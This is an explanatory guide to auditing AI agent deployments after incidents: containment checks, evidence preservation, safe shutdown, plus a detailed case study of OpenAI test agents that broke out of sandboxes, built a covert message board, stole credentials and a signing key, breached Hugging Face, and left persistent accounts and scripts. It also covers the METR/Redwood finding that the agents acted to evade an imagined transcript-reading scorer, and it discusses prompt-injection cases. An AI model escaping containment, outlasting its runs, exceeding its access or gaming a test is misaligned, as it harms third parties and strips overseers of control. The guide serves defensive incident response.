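# Auditing an AI agent deployment after an incident: what to check and how to write the findings

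## What a containment audit is and what evidence it needs

A containment audit examines, after an incident, whether the limits on an AI agent held, whether they hold now, and what the agent left behind. An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps, together with the software that runs it. Containment means the limits on what the agent can reach, change and keep, and the means of stopping it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring agents, describes them as taking instructions in ordinary language, forming plans and acting on them with limited or no human oversight. Incidents therefore often have no witness, and investigators have to work from records.

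### The parts of an agent

Suppose an online shop has a customer-support agent that can issue refunds, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The model, which is what most people mean by "the AI", only takes in and produces text. It cannot fetch the message or pay anyone. Surrounding software collects the customer's message, adds the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt) and sends both to the model. The model outputs a request to look up the order, and the software looks it up and returns the result. The model then outputs a request for a £30 refund, which the software sends to the payment service. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, call this software scaffolding. It may also filter the model's inputs and outputs.

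The order lookup and the payment service are tools. The agent needs credentials to use them, such as a key that the payment service accepts as proof of the shop's authority. Many agents also have memory, which is stored notes that the software gives the model in later conversations. One note might say that this customer prefers email to phone calls.

These parts can fail separately, and one can remain after another is switched off or replaced. The shop can switch off the model while the payment key stays valid. It can install a newer model, which will work from the old notes. An auditor who hears "we turned it off" should ask which part was turned off.

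### How the audit differs from neighbouring work

Incident response aims to stop the harm. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published as Special Publication 800-61, Revision 3. It uses "containment" for what responders do to keep an incident from expanding. In an audit, the word covers the limits on the agent, including those in place before the incident, and the auditor also checks the responders' measures. In a small firm, the same two people may handle both the response and the audit, which makes it easy to assume that the emergency measures worked because they were applied.

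A containment audit starts from something an agent did, whereas evaluation before release tests what an agent might do under conditions the testers choose. Terminology in this area is inconsistent. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, reserve "auditing" for scrutiny before deployment and call the work after an incident "forensics", meaning an investigation whose findings can withstand a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute. A containment audit is close to forensics in that sense, but auditors must also determine whether the agent is under control today.

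Trout and colleagues suggest investigating agent incidents the way aviation investigators approach accidents, looking behind the technical failure to maintenance schedules, training and communication. For an agent, that includes asking whether the company ignored warnings from its own tests and whether anyone was in a position to step in. They also argue that fear of liability discourages such candour, and they see signs in cyber insurance that companies bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The worry is reasonable, although insurers, who have an interest in seeing those findings, are well represented among the report's contributors. An audit cannot remove the fear of liability, but the auditor can keep to what happened and why, and leave fault to whoever has the authority to decide it.

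### The four checks

A containment audit checks for runtime presence, which means anything of the agent that can still act, including running processes, scheduled jobs, live credentials, and code it left on other machines. At the shop, this could be a nightly job that retries failed refunds and keeps paying them after the chat has closed. A small playbook from AI Investigations (2026), still at version 0.1, has a useful list of places to look, including sub-agents, cloud deployments, and new accounts or keys. Under the playbook, responders may ask the agent to stop, once and on the record, but must never rely on the result. This check is a large job by itself when many agents run at once, as in the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

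Memory authority means who may write to the agent's stored memory and what a stored entry may make the agent do. Suppose the auditor finds a note that a certain customer qualifies for refunds of any size. If the customer could plant that note by claiming it in a chat, and the agent acts on notes without checking them, closing the chat does not fix the problem because the note is still in memory. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), has separate playbooks for attacks on memory and for prompt injection (text planted in material the agent reads, which the agent then follows as an instruction).

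The auditor also has to establish what the agent wrote and where. Write behaviour covers every change the agent made outside its own working context, intended or not. Besides issuing the refunds, the agent may have sent emails, edited order records or changed a delivery address. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. An auditor who checked only for the result the user asked for would have missed the damage.

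Finally, the auditor determines which rules the agent broke. Its operating rules are the instructions, permissions and procedures it was meant to follow. Some may never have been written down, and others may conflict. For example, the shop's system prompt may limit refunds to £50 while the payment service accepts any amount. A £900 refund would then break an instruction but stay within the agent's permissions.

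This division is a way to organise the subject, not an official standard, and "containment audit", "runtime presence" and "memory authority" are not settled terms in any standard. The categories also overlap in real incidents. For example, a scheduled job that the agent created is something it wrote and may also still be running, so the auditor should list it under both.

### Causes, and the records that test them

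The four checks establish what happened. Ezell and colleagues offer the most usable framework for explaining why. They draw on the study of human error in fields such as aviation and treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes.

System factors are furthest back in the chain. They are the features of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next, including the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to one use: how clearly someone defined the task, which tools the agent had and how they behaved, and what information it received. Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, and the framework sorts them by the function that failed. The agent may overlook an input (observation), misjudge what the input means (understanding), choose a bad course of action (decision-making) or carry out a good one badly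 (action execution). Ezell and colleagues stress that these labels describe visible flaws in behaviour and don't imply a human-like mind. They also concede that the boundary between system and contextual factors can blur, and advise putting a factor in the category that best points to a repair.

Investigators need three kinds of information to test these possible causes. The first is activity logs, which hold the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers, and the model's reasoning text where the developer keeps it. The second is system documentation and access, which includes the exact model version, its settings, the record of changes to it and, in serious cases, use of the system itself to reconstruct the incident. The third is tool information, which covers what each tool allowed, the credentials it required, its state before and after, and the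 errors it returned.

Suppose the shop's agent pays a £900 refund on an order nobody returned, and the customer's email contained text addressed to the agent. The planted text could succeed only if other things also went wrong, so "prompt injection", the first explanation anyone will offer, is incomplete. The table lists the possible causes.

| Possible cause | Record to open | What would confirm it | What would rule it out |
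|---|---|---|---|
| System: the instructions set no refund limit | System prompt in force that day, with its change log | The live version contains no limit | The limit appears in the text the model received |
| System: the input filter missed the planted text | Scaffolding logs | The email passed through the filter without a flag | The filter removed the text before the model received it |
| Contextual: the email carried an instruction | External content as the model received it | The text appears in the input before the refund request | A complete log of the run's inputs contains no such text |
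| Contextual: the payment tool allowed too much | Tool permissions and the payment service's own log | The tool accepted £900 with no approval | The tool enforced a cap and a person approved an exception |
| Cognitive: the agent took the email's text for the shop's instruction | Reasoning text, read beside the actions that followed | The reasoning treats the text as an order from the shop, and the refund follows | Hard to rule out; reasoning that gives another ground, such as a misread order, counts against it |
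| Cognitive: the agent identified the text as foreign and complied anyway | Reasoning text, read beside the actions that followed | The reasoning marks the text as suspect, and the refund follows | Hard to rule out, for the same reason |

Several rows may be true at once, and each needs a different repair. For example, a better filter won't fix a payment tool that has no cap.

The last column depends on coverage, the share of the relevant activity that the auditor's records contain. A log with gaps can still show that the planted text reached the model, but it can't show that no such text did. Reasoning text needs separate caution because, as Ezell and colleagues note, what a model writes before acting does not always reflect the process that produced the action.

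EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what an outsider can and cannot learn without these records. A malicious email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the scaffolding had failed to catch the malicious input and the harmful output, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had distinguished them and complied anyway. They would have needed the activity logs, the reasoning text and the change logs for Copilot's defences to settle that question and to judge whether the fix was adequate.

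The shop would do better than an outsider, but its access is also limited. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access: white-box, where the investigator has the model's internals and training data; grey-box, where they have a deployment's logs, prompts, memory and tool records; and black-box, where they have only inputs and outputs. A shop that rents its model from a developer has grey-box access. It can trace how the email led to the refund, but it cannot test whether something in the training data made the model unusually compliant, and it should report that question as open. Dehghantanha and Homayoun proposed the scheme in a position paper and describe it as a first scaffold, not yet tried on a body of real investigations. Even without the scheme, an investigator's access limits how confident their conclusions can be.

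The company determined earlier whether the records would exist, often without thinking of audits. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), written by Deloitte Italy staff for the Cloud Security Alliance, gives a minimum: prompts, outputs, tool calls, queries to any document store, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. That list omits changes to memory, which CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* includes. Without a record of those changes, an auditor can read a note's current text but may not learn who wrote it or when.

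Logs also expire. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies; some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing. Microsoft's *Incident Response Workflow* for agents keeps execution traces for 90 days unless the operator changes the setting, and keeps the record of policy decisions for three years beyond the investigation. An auditor who arrives in the fourth month may therefore be able to see which rule the software applied but not reconstruct the rest of the run. Short retention helps protect the personal details customers put into chats, and Meghnagi and colleagues recommend strict access controls, masking and time limits for such logs.

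### The order of work

Auditors first preserve the records, before anyone changes anything, then set the scope, run the checks, write the findings, and verify the repairs. Much of the trouble comes from skipping the early steps, usually when a well-meaning engineer corrects the system prompt before anyone has saved the old one.

Investigators first preserve the evidence that will disappear soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order for AI systems, adapted from one long used in computer forensics. It starts with the memory of the chips that run the model, which investigators can rarely recover, followed by the assembled input to the model, network traffic in transit, the working memory of the host machine, logs, document stores, the agent's saved traces and memory, and finally the model's weights and training data. For the shop, this means saving the current conversation state, suspending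 automatic deletion of logs, and taking a dated copy of the memory store, with a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the copy). Seventh place looks too low for the memory of an agent that is still serving customers, since any new conversation may rewrite it. It is safer to copy the memory at the same time as the logs.

The shop should also record the exact model version and settings. A developer can update or retire a hosted model without notice, so the shop may end up examining a different system from the one that paid the refund. Nelson and colleagues add that investigators should record their own actions and protect those records. Otherwise, a later reader may not be able to tell the agent's changes from the auditor's.

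An audit's scope is the set of agents, systems and dates it covers. It should extend past the known damage, because Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search beyond the known targets can leave an incident running unnoticed elsewhere. Meghnagi and colleagues ask what was reachable from the compromised session: which documents the agent could retrieve, which tools it could call, and which other systems trusted its output. If the refund agent could also edit customer addresses, the address records are in scope even if no one has complained. The date range should also be wide. Microsoft's workflow has responders review the last 24 hours of logs to assess the extent of a high-severity incident, which is sensible for a first look but far too short for an audit. Meghnagi and colleagues open with the example of a prompt injection that had been working for three weeks.

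The auditor should check runtime presence first, because an agent that is still acting will keep altering the evidence for the other checks. The auditor then reconstructs the sequence of events from the logs. Running the agent again on the same email is a poor substitute, because the same malicious text may succeed in one session and fail in the next. A clean second run therefore does not show that the first was harmless. Auditors often want an AI model to help them through long logs, but Meghnagi and colleagues caution that a model's safety training may lead it to refuse material that contains attack text. They suggest arranging access in advance to another model in an isolated environment.

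The findings then state the rule, what the auditor observed, the cause and the effect. The audit stays open until someone has made the repair and tested it. Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations check restored systems for signs of compromise and deal with root causes before putting those systems back into use. With agents, a change to the prompt or the model can alter behaviour in places that seem unrelated, so Meghnagi and colleagues call for running a standing set of hostile and ordinary tests after every repair.

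One successful test is weak evidence that a repair works. If the planted text worked one time in ten before the repair, a repair that did nothing would still pass a single attempt 90 per cent of the time. It would pass thirty independent attempts only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9^30), so thirty clean attempts are stronger evidence.

### Preserving evidence and shutting down

Preserving evidence before containing the agent is sound advice unless the agent is still causing serious harm, such as paying out £900 a minute. Ending the agent's process erases the machine's working memory and any model input that wasn't logged. Rebuilding the agent from a clean copy may delete files it wrote locally, and clearing the agent's memory destroys the main evidence for the second check.

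Nelson and colleagues do not resolve this conflict. They tell organisations to balance quick recovery against a more thorough investigation, and say that every strategy has trade-offs. They are firmer about deliberately delaying containment, as some organisations do when they let an intruder continue inside a monitored environment to gather evidence. They call this potentially dangerous, because the intruder may gain further access or compromise other systems, and advise discussing it with the legal department first. Their warning is about human attackers, but it applies at least as strongly to an agent, which can take many actions in the time it takes to convene a meeting.

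Revision 3 deliberately leaves out detailed procedures because they change too often for a fixed document. Material specific to agents has begun to appear. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on adopting agentic AI from six agencies in five countries. The more concrete suggestions for stopping an agent without losing the evidence come from industry and small projects, and they share the idea of removing the agent's access before shutting it down. Meghnagi and colleagues want operators to be able to revoke an agent's access to a single connected system within minutes, without redeploying the application. Microsoft's workflow has responders disable the affected tool or switch the agent to read-only mode where that exists. AI Investigations recommends cutting the network connection, then suspending the process with its memory intact and taking a snapshot.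 It accepts killing the process only when harm continues and nothing else will stop it, and then asks for a record of the exact time and who made the decision.

For the refund agent, the sensible first step is to revoke its permission to pay. This stops the payments and leaves the conversation state, logs and notes intact. But it works only if the agent has its own payment key. If the agent shares a key with the checkout page, revoking it also stops the shop from taking payments. Suspending the agent's process is also incomplete, because it doesn't stop a scheduled job elsewhere or a second copy of the agent that uses the same key.

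If no partial measure will stop serious harm, the shutdown should come first, and the auditor should record what evidence was lost. How much is lost depends mostly on earlier choices. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the shortest-lived evidence is often available only if someone had set up logging before the incident. An organization that already sends every model input, tool call and memory change to a store the agent cannot alter loses little evidence by shutting the agent down.

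## OpenAI and Hugging Face: checking that the agents have stopped

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. In the preceding weeks, OpenAI staff had twice investigated agents misusing the same internal server, and they rebuilt it the second time. Within two days, agents were reaching the internet through the rebuilt server. Both companies published detailed chronologies, so readers can trace what each attempt to stop the agents left running.

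### From the first notes to the rebuilt server

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where an agent can execute code without affecting anything outside. Many of these sandboxes had no internet access, but agents could download software from Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog and hosted by OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on this server on 12 May asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had intended. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server.

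People at OpenAI noticed the internet access in late May. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that the company then disallowed it, but this looks like a misreading. OpenAI wrote that a team saw "instances of disallowed internet access", meaning access that broke the rules, and its chronology contains no block before July. Before writing that someone blocked a route, an auditor should find a record of the block, such as a dated change to a firewall rule.

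On 26 June agents gained administrator rights on the server. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' own traffic took the server down late on 4 July.

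Responders then found an unauthorised account on the server, along with add-on programs that could run commands. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known route to administrator rights. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

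The rebuild closed the routes that responders knew about, but agents could still use the server and had the same incentive to look for another way out. For 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents also ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. Wiping the server deleted the notes but did not change that model, and OpenAI later found in its training records that training had reinforced this kind of unauthorised communication.

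### The attack and Hugging Face's cut-off

On 9 July agents took over a poorly protected application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, which gave them a base outside OpenAI. The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. On 11 July agents used such credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on its production machines. In under 13 hours they went from one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). By 13 July they had run code on 41 machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running the unreleased research model did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards played a smaller part.

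Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI-assisted system that sorts security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). Its staff closed the flaws, removed the attacker's foothold, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. When commercial models blocked requests to analyse the attack logs, the staff used GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own hardware. At that stage they did not know whose agents had attacked them.

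Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. It lists about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to a passage quoted by the security writer Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs in a sandbox the agents had used and compared them with its own platform logs. The total includes only the actions it could recover, so the true number may be higher. The last action came after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

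Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own machines, but it could not stop them at OpenAI, where they kept running for another six days.

### OpenAI's late recognition

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned back to OpenAI's network. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of accounts connected with the package server, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs.

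Much of the damage inside OpenAI happened in those five and a half hours. By 14:43 agents were reading 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud store. At 15:59 they gained full control of a machine beneath the server, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account. The agents also gained administrator control of a research cluster. Responders deleted the new account at 00:55 on 20 July, more than seven hours after they had begun stopping the runs.

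Later that day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack, and had come across OpenAI's server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

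Accounts of the case therefore give different days for its detection, depending on what they count:

- Late May, when an OpenAI team saw the message board and the internet access.
- 27 June, when an alert led responders to the ExploitGym run.
- 5 July, when responders found the server compromised and opened a security incident.
- About 13 July, when Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Its statement of Thursday 16 July gives only "earlier this week".
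- 19 July, when OpenAI received the alert that led it to stop the runs.
- 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face.

A report on the July activity is more useful if it gives separate times for the first signal, the first correct explanation and the first effective action, because the gaps between them show where the response was slow. If it has to give one date for OpenAI's detection of the activity, 19 July is the best supported.

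### What can outlast an agent's run

Most of the runtime presence in this case did not depend on the agents' original runs.

| What the agents left | Why ending their runs was not enough | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| A control script on Hugging Face's machines | It checked for new commands every five seconds and ran on another company's hardware | Hugging Face rebuilds the machines |
| A stolen signing key for the package server | Anyone holding it could create new administrator credentials | OpenAI replaces the key and rejects whatever the old one signed |
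| Access tokens valid for one year | They worked until they expired or someone revoked them | The server's operator revokes them |
| 22 administrator accounts | Accounts exist independently of the run that created them | Responders delete them, as they did on 20 July |
| A substituted software image stored under a trusted name | It would have run when another job requested the trusted image | Responders delete it and restore a verified copy |
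| Files and credentials in an outside storage account | The account belonged to a customer of another company | OpenAI preserves the evidence and the account's owner closes the access |

The control script and the substituted image are both automatic triggers. The script did act, and a separate evaluation run later collected some of the output from the compromised machines. One agent complained on the board that many machines under another agent's control were still producing output and that its own requests for a pause had no effect. OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran the substituted image, but the image could have stayed on the server long after the agent that planted it had finished.

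The signing key is the strongest evidence that stopping a single agent was not enough. Agents stole it on 13 July and left a copy, with the code for using it, in server storage that others could read. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found the copy and code and used them to regain administrator rights. Switching off the first model on 14 July would not have prevented that. OpenAI points out that these agents did not need to keep a hidden program running on the server, because they could issue themselves new credentials at any time. An auditor who searched only for running processes could have found none and wrongly concluded that the agents no longer had access.

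### The runtime-presence check, step by step

Neither company published a procedure for this check. The steps below draw on what their responders did and on what they missed.

1. List every process, scheduled job, sandbox, credential, external account and rented machine that the agent used or created, and every saved version of the model behind it. The list should come from system records, such as the identity system's list of accounts, cloud bills and network logs, because an agent's own account of what it made may be incomplete. Each item needs a named person who can switch it off. Some items will belong to other companies, so the auditor should ask them what they can see. OpenAI found an outside storage account by examining a file the agents had published there, and that account led it to the Hugging Face credentials.

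2. Save a copy of the evidence, then revoke access. Start with any key that can create other credentials, because an agent that holds one can replace whatever else the responders revoke. Then disable the remaining credentials and accounts, and stop the processes and scheduled jobs, with as little delay between these actions as possible. If an item belongs to someone else, tell the owner immediately.

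3. Confirm from outside the agent's reach that nothing reconnects. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool, so a clean result from that tool alone would have been weak evidence. Firewall logs held in a separate account are better, as are the records of a cloud provider or another affected company. The auditor should also try each revoked credential and check that the system refuses it. Failed connections matter too. At 12:56 on 6 July, less than twelve hours after the rebuilt server came online, it rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. The new restrictions had held, but something was still trying to get out.

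4. Watch for a stated period, and set its length before the watch begins. It should be longer than the longest interval between any scheduled jobs on the list, and it should include normal work. A quiet server on 6 July proved little, because cybersecurity evaluations were paused and the agents came back once OpenAI restarted them. If anything reconnects, the period starts again.

5. Record who confirmed each item, when and by what method. By 23 July, in OpenAI's words, all workloads using the research model's family "were reported shut down". On 29 July staff found and shut down another version with little traffic. OpenAI does not identify who made the earlier report or how they had checked. There is a similar gap in its event table, where someone or something deleted agent-created software and storage volumes at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs. If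 responders did this, it was containment. If agents did it, they were removing evidence, and the auditor needs to look for what else they removed.

For the online shop's refund agent, the list might have only six or seven lines: the chat software, the nightly job that retries failed refunds, the payment key, the email login, any second copy of the agent, and the saved model settings. The steps are the same, and the payment provider's log can serve as the record from outside the shop's systems. If the shop also runs a monthly reconciliation job, it has to watch for more than a month, or disable both jobs and confirm that neither starts again.

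### Which of OpenAI's repairs can be tested

OpenAI's first group of repairs isolates high-risk code, which must now run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls, with no direct or indirect access to the live internet. A tester can check this by putting a harmless program in a sandbox and having it try to reach an outside address by every available path, then disabling one layer to see whether the other still blocks it. OpenAI has begun using its own models to attack these boundaries and plans to do so continuously. A pass would show that the attempted routes are closed, but it would not rule out another unknown flaw, and agents used several previously unknown flaws in July. Only OpenAI can run such tests unless it gives someone else access.

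The second repair is to monitor the models' reasoning text, or chain of thought. OpenAI requires this for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Auditors can easily check coverage by comparing the list of such runs with the list of monitored ones, but detection is harder to test. OpenAI reports that its current system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitoring for exactly these kinds of behaviour. A better test would use staged misconduct that the people who built the monitor had not seen.

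Response deadlines are the easiest repair to check from records. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. An auditor can arrange an unannounced alert on a Sunday night and time the response. If the pause rule had applied to the alert of 19 July and responders had been paged immediately, the pause would have been due at 12:33, more than two hours before agents were reading the 956 secrets.

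The rule might have made less difference on 27 June. Responders knew that the alert was genuine and judged that the run could continue. The new rule would have overridden their decision only if someone had classed the alert as severe, and OpenAI was still developing its severity framework when it published the report. An auditor should take old alerts, including that one, and ask the on-call staff to classify them without knowing what happened next.

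OpenAI is also changing who has authority to pause. Paged responders may end the relevant experiments, and a new protocol will set out who can stop activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. The test is a drill in which the person on call stops a real run without asking a manager, and someone else then checks that every copy has ended. In August, OpenAI was still building the company-wide tool for halting evaluations and the system for ending them automatically when nobody answers a page. An audit should list these as planned and leave the finding open until someone has tested them.

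### Whether the main failure was incident response

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to missed warning signs and gaps in monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In July, Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) had carried a broader complaint from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security. She said that laboratories and government evaluators had no working ability to contain and monitor escaping agents or to warn the people affected.

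The chronology strongly supports this criticism. A team knew about the message board in May, and responders knew about it on 27 June, but the leaders handling the outage on 5 July either did not know about it or did not understand its significance. They had evidence of an administrator-level compromise and still restarted cybersecurity evaluations two days later. Keeping ExploitGym off until someone had explained how the agents were cooperating would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, with little downside beyond a delay in testing.

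OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. It lists weaknesses in response and escalation among the causes, along with the models' misaligned behaviour and the absence of safeguards that it uses in its public products. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI writes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It goes further in the shorter public account of the same date, where it writes that they "should have" and so admits that staff ought to have acted. Both accounts add that this is clear with hindsight, and OpenAI says that its review of the response continues.

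The responders can reasonably say that the significance of the May notes is clear only in hindsight, since most were requests for missing files, but that defence is weak for 5 July. A faster response would have limited the harm, but it would not have changed why agents looked for answers on other companies' systems. An audit should therefore record the agents' conduct and the responders' conduct as separate findings, each with its own repair.

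The response has received little outside scrutiny. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the decisions of 27 June and 5 July. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but as an expert retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI's report gives no reason for the advice on 27 June to let the run continue. An auditor would need to interview the on-call staff and see what information they had when they gave that advice.

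## The METR and Redwood investigation: how far the records can be trusted

The chronologies that OpenAI and Hugging Face published rest on each company's own records, and few outsiders have been able to check them. The main exception is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a 91-page report dated 26 August 2026. The three investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Auditors can use their method as a model, because they measured how much of the record they held, looked for entries that agents had falsified, and published what they could not check.

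### The terms of access

On 29 July OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part and how OpenAI was using them, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how their reasoning developed, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the ExploitGym test itself contributed to the misconduct. OpenAI asked for the last question. It also set the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own handling of the incident was out of scope, so the on-call decision of 27 June was not open to review even though it fell within that period.

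Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that they could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could request data, but they could not query OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They could not run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told them its own researchers had no access either.

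METR took no payment, which is its standard policy, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models. The team used about $400,000 worth for the analysis. OpenAI controlled the supply of credits and how fast the team could use them. The limit was 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and 400 million by the third. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms.

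### How the set of transcripts grew

The investigators worked from two sets of records. The first was a copy of the agents' main message board, with about 1.2 million entries. These made up a little over 70,000 separate messages and files, because agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and reasoning text of one agent run. The investigators matched messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, which let them find out why an agent had posted a request and what other agents did about it.

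The investigators did not have most of the transcripts at the start. On the first visit OpenAI supplied about 80, then roughly 200 more when they asked for a broader set. Their first draft said they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had put the set together or what it left out. OpenAI then invited them back.

On the second visit, the investigators tested the set, which by then held about 285 transcripts, by drawing 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and for only three of those could the investigators find the transcript of the agent that wrote the message. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 attack messages, found transcripts for a quarter of them, and estimated that the set held roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity. After the second draft reported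 the gap, OpenAI collected a larger set and invited the investigators back.

Much of the gap comes from how the transcripts were selected. OpenAI had assembled the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. This search finds runs that already look like intrusions and misses agents that did supporting work elsewhere. For the third visit, OpenAI pulled every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the earlier set. The second rule is better because it selects by participation and someone else can repeat it.

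The fuller set of records changed the investigators' account of what had happened. "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the board, was the name of an agent, and usually referred to one that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. Until the third visit, the investigators had thought it was a stage in a joint project. Greenblatt wrote that the team's understanding of the agents' aims shifted greatly on that visit (quoted in Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

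Wijk and colleagues found that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automated scorer worked. Agents on the board had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours, but they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had described the goal of the attack as stealing test solutions, which was a natural reading of the known actions. A company that accepts that explanation will guard its answer keys better, which would do little about agents that already had the answers.

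### What the coverage test established

Wijk and colleagues tested coverage again on the larger set. They randomly sampled 100 messages sent between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files, and instructed an AI agent to search every transcript for the exact action that wrote each message.

The AI agent found the action for 93 messages. For six more, it found only the agent that probably wrote the message or the script that sent it. In most of these six cases, the transcript ended too early, or part of the run was missing because the agent's machine had reset to an earlier state. One message had no identifiable author. The published breakdown adds up to 101, so one message probably appears in two categories.

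The investigators concluded that agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90 per cent of it. The second figure is lower because an agent's transcript can be incomplete. An auditor should report both figures, since having logs from every agent does not mean having a record of everything each agent did. As a cross-check, the team separately estimated that resets had erased 3 to 4 per cent of what these agents did after finding the board.

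A sample of 100 may look too small for more than 60,000 messages, but for a random sample the precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample. The rule of three gives a quick estimate. Suppose an auditor draws n items at random and finds every one in the logs. If the true missing share is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5 per cent gives the largest missing share that is still reasonably plausible:

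(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3, and for small p this gives p ≈ 3/n.

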